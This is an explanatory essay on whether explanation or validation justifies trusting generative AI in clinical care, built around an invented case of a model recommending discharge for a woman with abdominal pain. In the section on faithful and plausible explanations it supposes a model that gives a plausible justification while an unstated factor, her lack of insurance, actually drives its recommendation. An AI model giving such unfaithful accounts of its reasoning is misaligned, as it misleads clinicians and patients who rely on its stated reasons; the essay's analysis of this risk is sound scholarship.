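# Explanation and audit as grounds for trusting generative AI in clinical care

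## What does it mean to explain a clinical AI model, or to audit one?

Generative models in medicine produce new text, images or sequences of events, whereas older clinical software returned a score or a label. Hospitals use language models to summarise records and draft notes, and researchers test them on diagnosis. Other generative models learn from millions of patient records to forecast what will happen to a patient next. Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain why one of these models produced a given output, and people disagree about what clinicians should rely on instead. Some think clinicians and patients need reasons, while others think careful testing and independent examination can be enough, as they are for many drugs whose mechanism remains unclear. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) describes these two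 approaches, explanation and validation, as "paths to trust".

### One recommendation, four questions

Suppose a 47-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department late in the evening with abdominal pain. By midnight the pain has eased. Her temperature and white-cell count are normal, and an ultrasound shows nothing unusual. The notes also record that she lives alone and has no health insurance. A language model in the hospital's record software processes the notes and recommends discharge with a check-up in two days. Its short justification is that the pain has settled and the tests show no sign of infection. The clinician on duty has to decide how far to rely on this output.

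The case is invented, but cases like it are common. Abdominal pain accounts for roughly 10 million emergency visits a year in the United States, and most end in discharge, according to *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*. Emergency doctors call the choice between discharging, admitting and transferring a patient "disposition", and researchers already ask language models to make it. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* tests a general-purpose model from OpenAI on this choice.

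The clinician who hesitates over the recommendation could be asking any of four things:

- Why did the model recommend discharge for this woman?
- How does the model work in general, across all the patients whose notes it might process?
- How often is it right?
- Who answers for it if she comes back the next night with a burst appendix?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes explaining a particular output from explaining a model as a whole. A clinician could have a good general account of which findings affect the model's recommendations and still not know what led to the recommendation for a particular patient.

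The question "How often is it right?" requires a standard for what counts as right. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which describes a group of cooperating medical language models, includes a prompt that tells the model to predict the disposition the emergency department actually recorded, "not the ideal plan". By that standard, a model can score well by reproducing the department's habits, good and bad. The same models might rank differently under another standard, such as whether discharged patients come to harm within a month.

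Responsibility is a matter of people and institutions, and facts about the software only partly settle it. Hatherley and colleagues discuss "institutional explanations", which cover the design decisions behind a system and the reasons for trusting the company and engineers who made it. Such an explanation does not by itself make the company or its engineers responsible for a particular clinical decision.

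### How the models produce their output

A language model works by predicting the next word. *Generative AI in Medicine* (Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as estimating p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software picks a word, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the text is complete. Developers usually train such a model first on a huge body of text, then on examples of instructions with reasonable responses, and finally on people's choices between pairs of responses.

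In the discharge case, the notes are the start of the sequence and the recommendation is its continuation. Software that draws words in proportion to their probabilities can produce different continuations from the same notes. If the model gave "discharge" a probability of 0.7 and "admit" 0.3, about three in ten runs would end in advice to admit the patient.

A health-record model does the same with events instead of words. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, which the record-software company Epic developed with researchers at Microsoft and Yale. The developers turned each patient's record into a chronological sequence of tokens, which stand for things such as diagnoses, medication orders, laboratory results and the passage of time. They trained the model to predict the next event, using 115 billion events from 118 million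 patients. To make a forecast, the software takes in one patient's history, generates many possible continuations and counts how many include the outcome in question. If 7 of 100 simulated months for the woman in the case contain a return visit that ends in admission, the forecast risk is 7%.

Other models use the same approach as Comet. *Foresight* (2022) applied it to British hospital records, and *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* presents Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 0.4 million participants in the UK Biobank research project. Epic's model is the closest to clinical use. The company has renamed it Curiosity and says it will summarise its simulated timelines for clinicians as they work. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that twenty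 healthcare organisations were validating the model in August 2026 and that Epic planned to release it inside its record software in March 2027. The abdominal-pain paper tests this model on adults whom emergency departments had sent home. The clinician in the discharge case may therefore soon see a percentage calculated from simulated futures alongside a paragraph written by a language model.

The argument about explaining medical AI began with simpler programs, which Shanmugam and colleagues call predictive models. These take an input, such as a clinical note, and return a label, such as whether the note indicates cancer. A classifier for the discharge case might take a dozen fixed measurements and return one number, the risk that the woman will need admission. Explaining that number has a fairly definite meaning, namely saying which measurements pushed it up or down. A language model's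 paragraph contains a recommendation, a follow-up interval and a justification, and a reader can ask for an explanation of each of these and of what the paragraph leaves out.

Generative models also have more uses than a classifier. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a single assistant at a European university hospital that clinicians used mostly to summarise records, look things up and draft notes. Evidence that it summarises well would not show that it drafts well. Companies also release new versions quickly, as Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) point out in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, so what a hospital learned about its model in spring may not apply to the version it runs in autumn.

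Finally, the hospital often has no copy of the model. Many developers keep a model's weights private. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The hospital therefore sends text to the developer's system and gets text back. Earlier research on model-written emergency discharge notes relied mainly on such proprietary models, according to *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*.

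### Opacity and secrecy

Hatherley and colleagues borrow two definitions from earlier philosophical work. A model has *training opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say how its training data produced its parameters (here, its weights). It has *inference opacity* when they cannot say why a given input led to a given output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using the terms "learning opacity" and "prediction opacity".

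The two kinds of opacity also have different causes. Training is highly sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the examples, so nobody can work out the finished model from the data alone. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to the model's size. A person cannot hold millions of parameters in mind at once, let alone follow their combined effect.

For the woman with abdominal pain, inference opacity means that an expert with full access to the model could not tell whether it wrote "discharge" because of her normal white-cell count or her lack of insurance. Training opacity means that the expert could not tell which training texts led the model to take insurance into account, if it does. A health-record model may also retain information from particular people's records, which is called memorisation.

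Commercial secrecy is a separate problem, in which somebody has the information and withholds it. A contract, a regulator or a change of company policy could bring it out. The hospital in Yuksel's paper runs its assistant on its own premises with Qwen3-235B, a model whose developer has published the weights. Its engineers can look up any of the roughly 235 billion parameters, but the inference opacity remains. Conversely, a company might guard a ten-line scoring rule as a trade secret even though any nurse could follow it.

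### Four kinds of explanation

The most direct kind of explanation is a model simple enough to read. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) calls this explainable modelling. A small decision tree is an example: admit if the temperature is above 38°C; if not, admit if the white-cell count is above a set limit; otherwise discharge. The rule that makes the decision is also the explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model decides. Language models are far too large to be read this way.

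Post hoc feature scores come from a second method, applied to the model afterwards to find out which parts of the input mattered. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, such as the woman's notes with some words deleted, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, valid only for inputs close to this patient's, and the largest weights mark the most influential words. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and this patient's prediction among the features. A feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. If a classifier gives the average patient a 20% risk of needing admission and this woman 8%, SHAP might assign −8 points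 to the eased pain, −7 to the white-cell count and +3 to her age, which add up to the 12-point reduction. In their general forms both methods need only inputs and outputs, so they can be used on models with closed weights. But they can only explain a number, so with a language model somebody has to choose one, such as the probability of the word "discharge", and the scores don't explain the rest of the generated text.

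A language model can also write its own reasons. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it intuitive to ask a system that generates readable text for a justification along with its answer. Step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer is called chain of thought. A language model computes each word from the words before it, so the text of its reasons can contribute to a recommendation only if it comes first. The *PrivMeSA* prompt asks for the predicted disposition and then "its clinical basis", so the written basis cannot have contributed to the prediction, though the same internal computation may have produced both.

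Health-record models do not produce written reasons, but Waxler and colleagues consider the models' simulated timelines a form of interpretability, since clinicians can read them one by one. A timeline might run from a fever on the third day to a scan and then to admission, which shows one way the outcome could come about. However, the timeline is itself a model output, so why the model produced it also needs explaining.

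The remaining kind of explanation describes the model's internals, which is the aim of a research field called mechanistic interpretability. A model computes many intermediate values between input and output. Researchers try to find patterns among these values that correspond to something recognisable, then alter a pattern and see whether the output changes. In the discharge case, they might look for a pattern that appears whenever the notes mention missing insurance, suppress it, and check whether the recommendation changes to admission. This work requires access to the model's weights.

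### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. If the missing insurance drove the recommendation in the discharge case, the model's justification of settled pain and clean tests would be plausible, since any colleague might have offered it, but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would have named the insurance, and the clinician would have found it a poor reason for discharge. Insurance could influence a model's recommendation in this way. The *PrivMeSA* prompt, for example, instructs its model to find out how the patient's care is paid for because such background "often changes disposition".

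An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the model's output, whether or not that output is right for the patient. A faithful explanation can therefore accompany a wrong recommendation, and the woman may be fit to go home even if the model's stated reasons had nothing to do with its output.

Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into two parts: a faithful explanation must be sound, meaning true to the model, and complete, meaning that it holds enough information to compute the output from the input. They also ask that an explanation be interpretable, by which they mean unambiguous and compact. They call it a challenge to achieve fidelity and interpretability together. A complete account of a model with billions of parameters, for example, will not be compact. An interpretable explanation is also not necessarily plausible, since a reader can understand it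 without believing it. With language models, the main worry is that readers will believe too readily. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language software in emergency care, warns that fluent text may encourage over-reliance even where the underlying reasoning is unsound.

### Evaluation, audit and trust

*Evaluation* is any systematic measurement of a model's behaviour. A hospital could run the discharge model on the notes of 3,000 past patients with abdominal pain. Among the patients the model would have sent home, the hospital could then count those who came back within a month and needed admission. Somebody still has to decide whether that number is good enough.

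An *audit* examines a system against stated criteria, and the auditor is answerable for the verdict. An auditor of the discharge model might check that the missed-admission rate stays under an agreed limit for patients over 75 as well as overall, that the ward is using the tested version, and that the hospital logs the model's recommendations. Ideally the auditor is independent of the developer, although Mesinovic and colleagues want auditing capacity inside companies as well as in bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration.

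An audit can also draw on explanations. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for Britain's National Health Service in which assurance of generative systems combines documentation of the whole system with a rationale for individual outputs. A person can therefore favour audit and still value explanations, and anyone who wants explanations may also want an auditor to check them.

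*Trust* is a person's attitude towards a model, and researchers often measure it by asking people about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questionnaire items such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?", along with a study that inferred trust from users' behaviour as the system made errors. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Markus and colleagues, following a European Commission expert group, require a trustworthy system to be lawful, ethical and robust. Researchers use the terms loosely, though. Mesinovic and colleagues, for example, define "trust" as the AI's ability to satisfy certain confidence measures in its predictions, which is much closer to trustworthiness.

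A clinician's trust in a model can stop matching the model's trustworthiness without anyone noticing. A month of sound, well-written advice might raise the clinician's trust in the discharge model. If the supplier then installed a new version overnight, that trust would carry over to software that nobody at the hospital had tested.

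## Can a good track record justify trusting a model nobody understands?

Suppose the hospital has tested its discharge model thoroughly with good results, but the clinician on duty cannot say why the model recommends sending the 47-year-old woman home. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether that matters, and Holm (2023) names their positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output if the model has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine sets for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the model produced that output. The views conflict only over models like this one, which have passed their tests but lack an explanation anyone can vouch for.

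People who hold the Validation View rely on four claims:

1. Medicine rightly uses treatments that work for reasons nobody knows.
2. The explanations available for an opaque model's individual outputs do not report how the model produced them.
3. Insisting on such explanations does harm, because it rules out accurate models and gives clinicians false confidence.
4. A good enough record of correct outputs is itself a reason to believe the next one.

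### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. Hardly anyone thinks these doctors acted irresponsibly, because experience had shown that the drugs helped. According to Holm, supporters of validation argue that if randomised trials can justify using a drug nobody can explain, equally rigorous tests can do the same for a model.

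Convincing explanations in medicine have also often been wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these participants developed more cancer, and died more often, than the control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, although somebody had a reason to expect each to work. A structural engineer's explanation of why a bridge will hold is good evidence because engineers know most of what affects a bridge, but in much of medicine a convincing explanation is weak evidence until somebody tests it.

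Human judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who decides that a trial result does not apply to a frail patient with three other illnesses may be unable to say exactly why, and an equally qualified colleague might decide otherwise. Colleagues can ask for the doctor's reasons, but the answer may be a rationalisation. Supporters of validation conclude that a ban on opaque models would hold software to a standard that clinical practice does not meet. Such a ban would also leave patients worse off wherever the opaque model was more accurate.

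### Explanations that only seem to explain

People hope that explainable AI will win the confidence of staff, show how a system reaches its decisions and reduce bias. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve these goals for decisions about individual patients. They consider rigorous validation a more direct route, both internal, on new cases from the source of the training data, and external, on cases from elsewhere. They ask for testing "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" (quoted by Holm), with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not fare worse, so a single accuracy score would be far from enough.

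Critics of patient-level explanations point to an "interpretability gap". A heat map of a lung image shows which region most affected a model's output, but not what about that region mattered. Clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. In the discharge case, if a feature-scoring method highlighted the words "lives alone", the clinician might likewise assume that the model had taken into account that nobody would be there to call an ambulance, although the score would show only that the words affected the output.

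Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), trace the problem to the way post hoc methods such as LIME imitate an opaque model. The imitation cannot be perfect, since a perfect one would be no different from the model itself, so the rationale it supplies fits the output but may have no causal connection with how the model produced it. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because clinicians wrongly think they understand the model better.

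They add that two nearly identical inputs can receive quite different explanations, and that a post hoc explanation may lead someone investigating a mistake to look for the cause in the wrong place. A rule that admitted only models with good approximations would exclude some of the most accurate ones, especially for images and genetic sequences. They accept that simple models do about as well when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements. A discharge score built from a dozen fixed measurements might be such a case, and a hospital that wanted only a score could reasonably choose one its clinicians can read. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers models that are readable by design the most promising answer to opacity in medicine, ahead of both post hoc explanation and reliabilism, the view that a reliable process is enough.

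Babic and colleagues themselves make an exception for rationing. If a system decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a readable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, so that everyone can know the rules beforehand. The exception may also apply to discharge recommendations, because when a hospital has two free beds and five patients who might need them, a discharge recommendation is also a decision about who gets a bed.

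### Computational reliabilism

If explanations do not make the clinician's belief reasonable, the model's reliability might. Reliabilism is the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone can justifiably believe the reading on a good thermometer without knowing any theory of heat. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021) brought it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, using the example of an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their account, staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable system produced it, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

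The formal definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results trustworthy | the process is unreliable and was right so far by luck)

A reliable or an unreliable process could produce a hundred correct doses in a row, but only a reliable one gives reason to expect the next dose to be right. It is hard to show that such a record was not luck. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on simulations: checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024), which is about comparing faces and voices in criminal cases, groups such evidence into technical, scientific and social "reliability indicators".

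Technical indicators for the discharge model would include its missed-admission rate on the hospital's 3,000 past patients, how closely those patients resemble the ones now arriving, and whether its recommendation stays the same when the notes are reworded. The quality of the programming also matters, since software that several people have reviewed deserves more confidence than a script one person wrote in a hurry.

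Scientific indicators concern whether established knowledge gives any reason to think the task is possible. Durán and colleagues illustrate this with a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, whose algorithm sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 90%. No accepted theory connects the shape of a face with crime. The police had supplied the photographs of criminals, while the others came from the web, so the algorithm may have learned to tell two kinds of photograph apart. An explanation that pointed to the curve of the nose or the distance between the eyes would not have made the result more believable. There is more reason to think the discharge model's task is possible, because doctors make the same decision from much the same information. But that shows only that the notes contain enough information to make the decision, and the model could still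 be relying on the line about insurance.

Social indicators include peer review, professional standards, certification and open debate among experts. For the discharge model, they might be an independent published study and a close review of its results by a group of emergency physicians.

There is no agreed way to weigh these indicators. One hospital may prefer the more accurate of two models, while another prefers the one tested on data from patients more like its own. If the supplier keeps most of the evidence secret, hospitals have to judge the model by the few indicators left, which Durán and colleagues call "the tyranny of the few".

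Reliabilists also have an argument against relying on explanations. An explanation method identifies which parts of the notes produced the recommendation, but the clinician needs a reason to believe it has identified them correctly. A second method that explains the first would need checking too. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this the transparency regress. It seems easy to stop the regress by testing the explanation method and counting how often it is right, just as reliabilists would test the model. Durán and Jongsma move some way towards this themselves. They write in their abstract that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency", but later propose transparency as a further indicator and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

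They also say that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Their example is a model that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the prediction can still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Holm agrees that an output alone cannot determine a treatment, since the choice also depends on the patient's values. Holm's case for explanation rests mainly on decisions that clinicians and patients share, and Holm accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

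### Reliable for which patients, and at what?

Suppose the discharge model would have sent home 2,000 of the hospital's 3,000 past patients, and 40 of them came back within a month and needed admission, a missed-admission rate of 2%. Of the 100 who had no insurance, 8 came back (8%). Of the 12 who were uninsured women in their forties living alone, none did (0%). All three rates are correct, and the woman in the emergency department belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data alone do not determine which one to use for this woman.

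Using the narrowest group does not solve the problem, because narrow groups are small. Even if the true rate among women like her were 22%, a sample of twelve would contain no returns about one time in twenty.

The choice of group can change the decision. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that how reliable a process must be depends on the moral stakes. If a hospital considers one missed case as bad as twenty unnecessary admissions, it should send a patient home only if her chance of needing admission, p, satisfies 20p < 1 − p, so p must be below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The overall rate of 2% is below this threshold, but the 8% rate for uninsured patients is above it.

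Durán and colleagues answer that the test data should represent the case at hand. If developers have tested a voice-comparison system only on native speakers of American English, nobody knows how it performs on anyone else. The advice is sound, but following it requires knowing which differences matter. Speech scientists know that accents matter, but nobody can be sure in advance which details of a patient's notes affect the output of an opaque clinical model. Durán and Jongsma mention that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

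Even a doubtful explanation can help a hospital decide what to test. If a feature-scoring method suggests that insurance affects a recommendation, the hospital has a reason to test the model separately on uninsured patients. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may draw testable hypotheses in this way from approximations of an opaque model. The explanation does not have to be faithful for this purpose, because the test will show whether uninsured patients fare worse.

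A model can also be reliable at a slightly different task from the one a hospital needs done. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have discharged people in serious danger.

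Caruana and colleagues preferred a readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. Supporters of validation argue instead that the network was right about who dies under current practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without intensive care, which nobody had tested. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open how the hospital would discover the mistake in time. More testing on past records would not have exposed the danger, since asthma patients in those records did survive more often. Somebody had to notice the odd pattern in the model, or run a trial in which its advice changed the care that patients received.

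### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A language model may have changed since the hospital tested it, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same compound this year as last year. This difference matters in practice, but it isn't inherent in the technology. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep one version for as long as it likes, and a contract could require an outside supplier to do the same. In either case, the hospital also keeps the old version's faults.

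The lack of a fixed indication is harder to solve. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses, and supporters of validation want a similar system for AI, in which developers would name the tasks, test the model on each and discourage other uses. That suits a system like RhythmAnalytics, which Babic and colleagues describe as a neural network that looks for more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat in electrocardiograms, but not an assistant that answers whatever a clinician types. Doctors who prescribe a drug outside its approved uses usually know they are doing so, whereas a clinician who asks the assistant about discharge and then about a drug dose may not notice that the hospital tested it on only one of these.

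Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a "credence good", something people use because they trust others who have checked it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but it is enough for them to know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts keep scrutinising it. However, Babic and colleagues also report that by 2021 most AI devices had entered the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A clinician who treated that clearance like drug approval would be relying on trials that mostly never took place. Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand more trials, at least for riskier devices, so their comparison is closer to a proposal for how regulation should work than a description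 of how it worked in 2021.

### Can a clinician borrow someone else's evidence?

Under classical reliabilism, a clinician's belief in a model's output is justified if the model is in fact reliable, even if neither she nor anyone else knows that it is. Schmidt and Blatt call this external justification. It is of little use to a clinician on duty who has to make a decision, because she cannot tell a reliable model from a lucky one. Schmidt and Blatt point out that computational reliabilism also requires people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. This is internal justification, which depends on what a particular person knows.

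The person using the software is also part of the process, so a hospital that tests only the software will miss differences in how reliably people form beliefs from its output. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Both see the same output, but one may be forming beliefs reliably and the other not. Clinicians could differ in the same way over a 7% risk forecast from a health-record model. One might know that the figure comes from counting simulated timelines and ask how well such counts have matched real events, while another might take it for a rate measured in real patients.

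Few clinicians could examine the evidence, even if the supplier published it. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users have to depend chiefly on certification, which requires institutions and industry standards. Durán and colleagues expect something similar in court, where the expert witness looks mainly at technical indicators and the judge relies more on accreditation, the state of scientific opinion and the expert's qualifications. An emergency doctor is usually in the judge's position, and her only sign that the model is reliable may be that her hospital bought it.

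A person can still be justified in trusting the model, but only if someone competent has examined the evidence and the person has good reason to believe this. The Validation View therefore needs its own explanation, covering who tested the model, on which patients and for what task. This explanation resembles the institutional explanations that Hatherley and colleagues recommend.

An excellent track record supports relying on the software, but it may not justify trust in the full sense. Durán and Pozzi define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers variously describe as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. A patient, for example, relies on her doctor's training and also expects the doctor to act in her interest. The people who chose and tested the software can certainly provide this extra factor, but it is disputed whether the software itself ever could.

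### In defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what an opaque model does, but deny that this makes them worthless. Human experts' explanations often fail to match the process that led to their judgements, yet their colleagues still rely on them. Useful accounts can also be literally false. Holm's example is the ideal gas law, which idealises how gases behave but still helps people understand them. On this view, the important thing is functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output will change when the input changes. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions.

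They also argue that an explanation can help a clinician justify a decision even if it misses the model's real reasons. For example, a manager might turn down a proposal by saying truthfully that there is no money, when the real motive is worry about losing influence. The lack of money is still a good reason to refuse. In the same way, settled pain and normal test results may be good grounds for sending the woman home, whatever led the model to recommend it.

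But Hatherley and colleagues notice a flaw in such justifications. The manager would still refuse if money became available, so anyone who planned around the stated reason would be misled. Likewise, if the model in the discharge case was really responding to the missing insurance, its recommendation might stay the same when the pain came back, misleading a clinician who had relied on the stated reason. Functional understanding therefore requires an explanation to be at least faithful enough that the output changes when the stated reasons change.

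The gas law is trustworthy because people have compared its predictions with real gases, and Holm says that explanation methods have yet to meet that standard. The standard matters because, as Hatherley and colleagues report, some post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained neural networks. Such a method needs its own track record before a clinician relies on it.

An explanation could still show what a model took into account in a particular case, which a track record cannot. Suppose the woman takes steroids, which can hide the signs of an infection, and the clinician wants to admit her although the model recommends discharge. Even if the clinician knows that the model is right 95% of the time, she can't tell from this whether it took the steroids into account. Hatherley and colleagues, following the philosopher Maya Krishnan, call this kind of difficulty the reconciliation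 problem. They list it separately from the problems of justifying reliance on a model and detecting discrimination, and they reject the idea that one solution could deal with all of them.

The Validation View looks strongest as an objection to a rule that every model must be explainable. Clinicians do not generally refuse to use what they cannot explain, and even a good explanation does not show that a model works. Blackman reviews the published arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. The Explanation View is still persuasive when a clinician disagrees with a model's output about one patient, and when a hospital does not know which patient groups to test the model on.

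### When the model writes paragraphs

Most of these arguments began with models that return a label or a number. Computational reliabilism, as Schmidt and Blatt quote it, justifies belief in a proposition, which is either true or false, such as "This image shows a melanoma." A discharge summary contains dozens of propositions, and the model may be reliable about only some of them. If a summary contains ten statements and each independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A summary can also mislead without stating anything false, for instance by leaving out the patient's steroids.

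It is also harder to say which process has the track record. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The blogger rodney works through it for a language model that diagnoses a fault in a computer program. The process could be using language models in general, using this model, using it on programming tasks, or using it on this type of error with this prompt, and each has a different success rate. The discharge recommendation has the same problem, since a small change to the hospital's standing instructions may create a process that nobody has tested. Repeated runs can also disagree, so the hospital has to test several outputs for each patient. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a journal editorial, calls for explicit tests of whether a generative system's sources support its statements and whether its answers stay consistent across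 inputs.

Generative models may make ersatz understanding more likely, because they supply fluent reasons of their own. But they also make it easy to let users change the input and see what happens, which Babic and colleagues suggest in place of explanations. The clinician, or more realistically the hospital's technical staff, could delete the line about insurance and run the model on the notes again. Suppose the model recommends discharge in 70 of 100 runs with the line and in 40 of 100 without it. The line then affects the recommendation for this patient, and the test doesn't require a second algorithm to imitate the model. The result does not show how the line has its effect inside the model, and it may not hold for the next patient. The hospital could check whether it holds for other patients by repeating the comparison on its 3,000 past cases.

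## What reasons are owed to the patient and the clinician?

Suppose everyone now accepts that the discharge model is reliable. Independent testers have tried it on patients like the 47-year-old woman, and its recommendations turn out well more often than the department's own. The woman and the clinician still need more than an accuracy figure. She has to agree to go home, and she may think the recommendation is wrong, while the clinician has to sign the discharge.

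### Justifying a decision and explaining its cause

Someone who asks for the reasons behind a recommendation may want to know what produced it or what makes it right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move a person to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Their example is John, who gives blood because the transfusion service will test it for a disease he fears he has. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

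A causal explanation of the discharge recommendation would show which parts of the notes led the model to write "discharge", and how. A justification would be that the pain has settled, the tests are normal, and a cited guideline allows such patients to go home. The clinician can check the justification against the patient, the chart and the guideline without knowing anything about the model.

Babic and his co-authors compare this with an American appeals court, which normally reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion, not the judge's private motives. They argue that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms of using it. They doubt that software should produce this justification, because it requires moral reasoning.

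But causes still matter in their account. They suggest that a society might insist that race or religion never enter into decisions about who gets a kidney. That rule governs what produces a decision, and a sound justification written afterwards cannot show that anyone followed it. Likewise, the discharge model might recommend discharging uninsured patients only when their pain has settled and their tests are clean, yet recommend a night in hospital for insured patients with the same findings. To discover this, somebody would have to compare the model's outputs for patients who differ only in their insurance.

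### What consent requires

To consent to going home, the woman needs to know what the alternatives are, what could happen under each, and how each fits with what matters to her. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a patient may not learn the last of these even from a reliable model. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live the six months until her granddaughter's birth. A model designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which give less weight to time in poor health, recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy. Her doctor cannot say why. The model may have predicted severe suffering, which might change Alice's mind, or too little extra life for her to see the child. It may also not have taken the birth into account.

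Muralidharan and colleagues think Alice needs an account that connects the recommended treatment to her own priorities. Assuring her that the recommendation suits her would not be enough. If a doctor she had known for thirty years said "trust me", the doctor might be right and Alice might have good grounds to believe it, but the doctor would still be taking over a decision that belongs to her. Learning how the model weighted its inputs would not help her much either.

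In the discharge case, the woman might dread a night alone with the pain, or she might dread the bill for a hospital bed. Her lack of insurance could therefore be a good reason for her to go home, even though it would be a bad reason for the model to send her. To decide, she needs to know her chance of having to come back, the warning signs, the cost of staying and whether she could remain for a few hours' observation, none of which requires an account of the model's internals.

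*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes a disagreement about whether consent ever requires an explanation of the AI's output. Opponents of this requirement point out that patients have always consented to drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Supporters reply that patients cannot assess a probability about their own care without knowing which features it depends on. The review concludes that an opaque diagnosis is no greater obstacle to consent than an idiopathic one, where doctors can name the condition but not its cause. That seems right for consent to treatment, provided the patient knows how uncertain the diagnosis is.

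Accuracy figures can be hard for patients to use. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* suggests telling patients how well a system performs, and gives the example of IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. IDx-DR detects 87.2% of cases and correctly clears 90.7% of people without the condition. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, it will flag about 87 of them, along with about 84 of the 900 who don't. A flagged patient then has only about an even chance of having the condition. She needs to know that chance, but she can't work it out from the two percentages alone.

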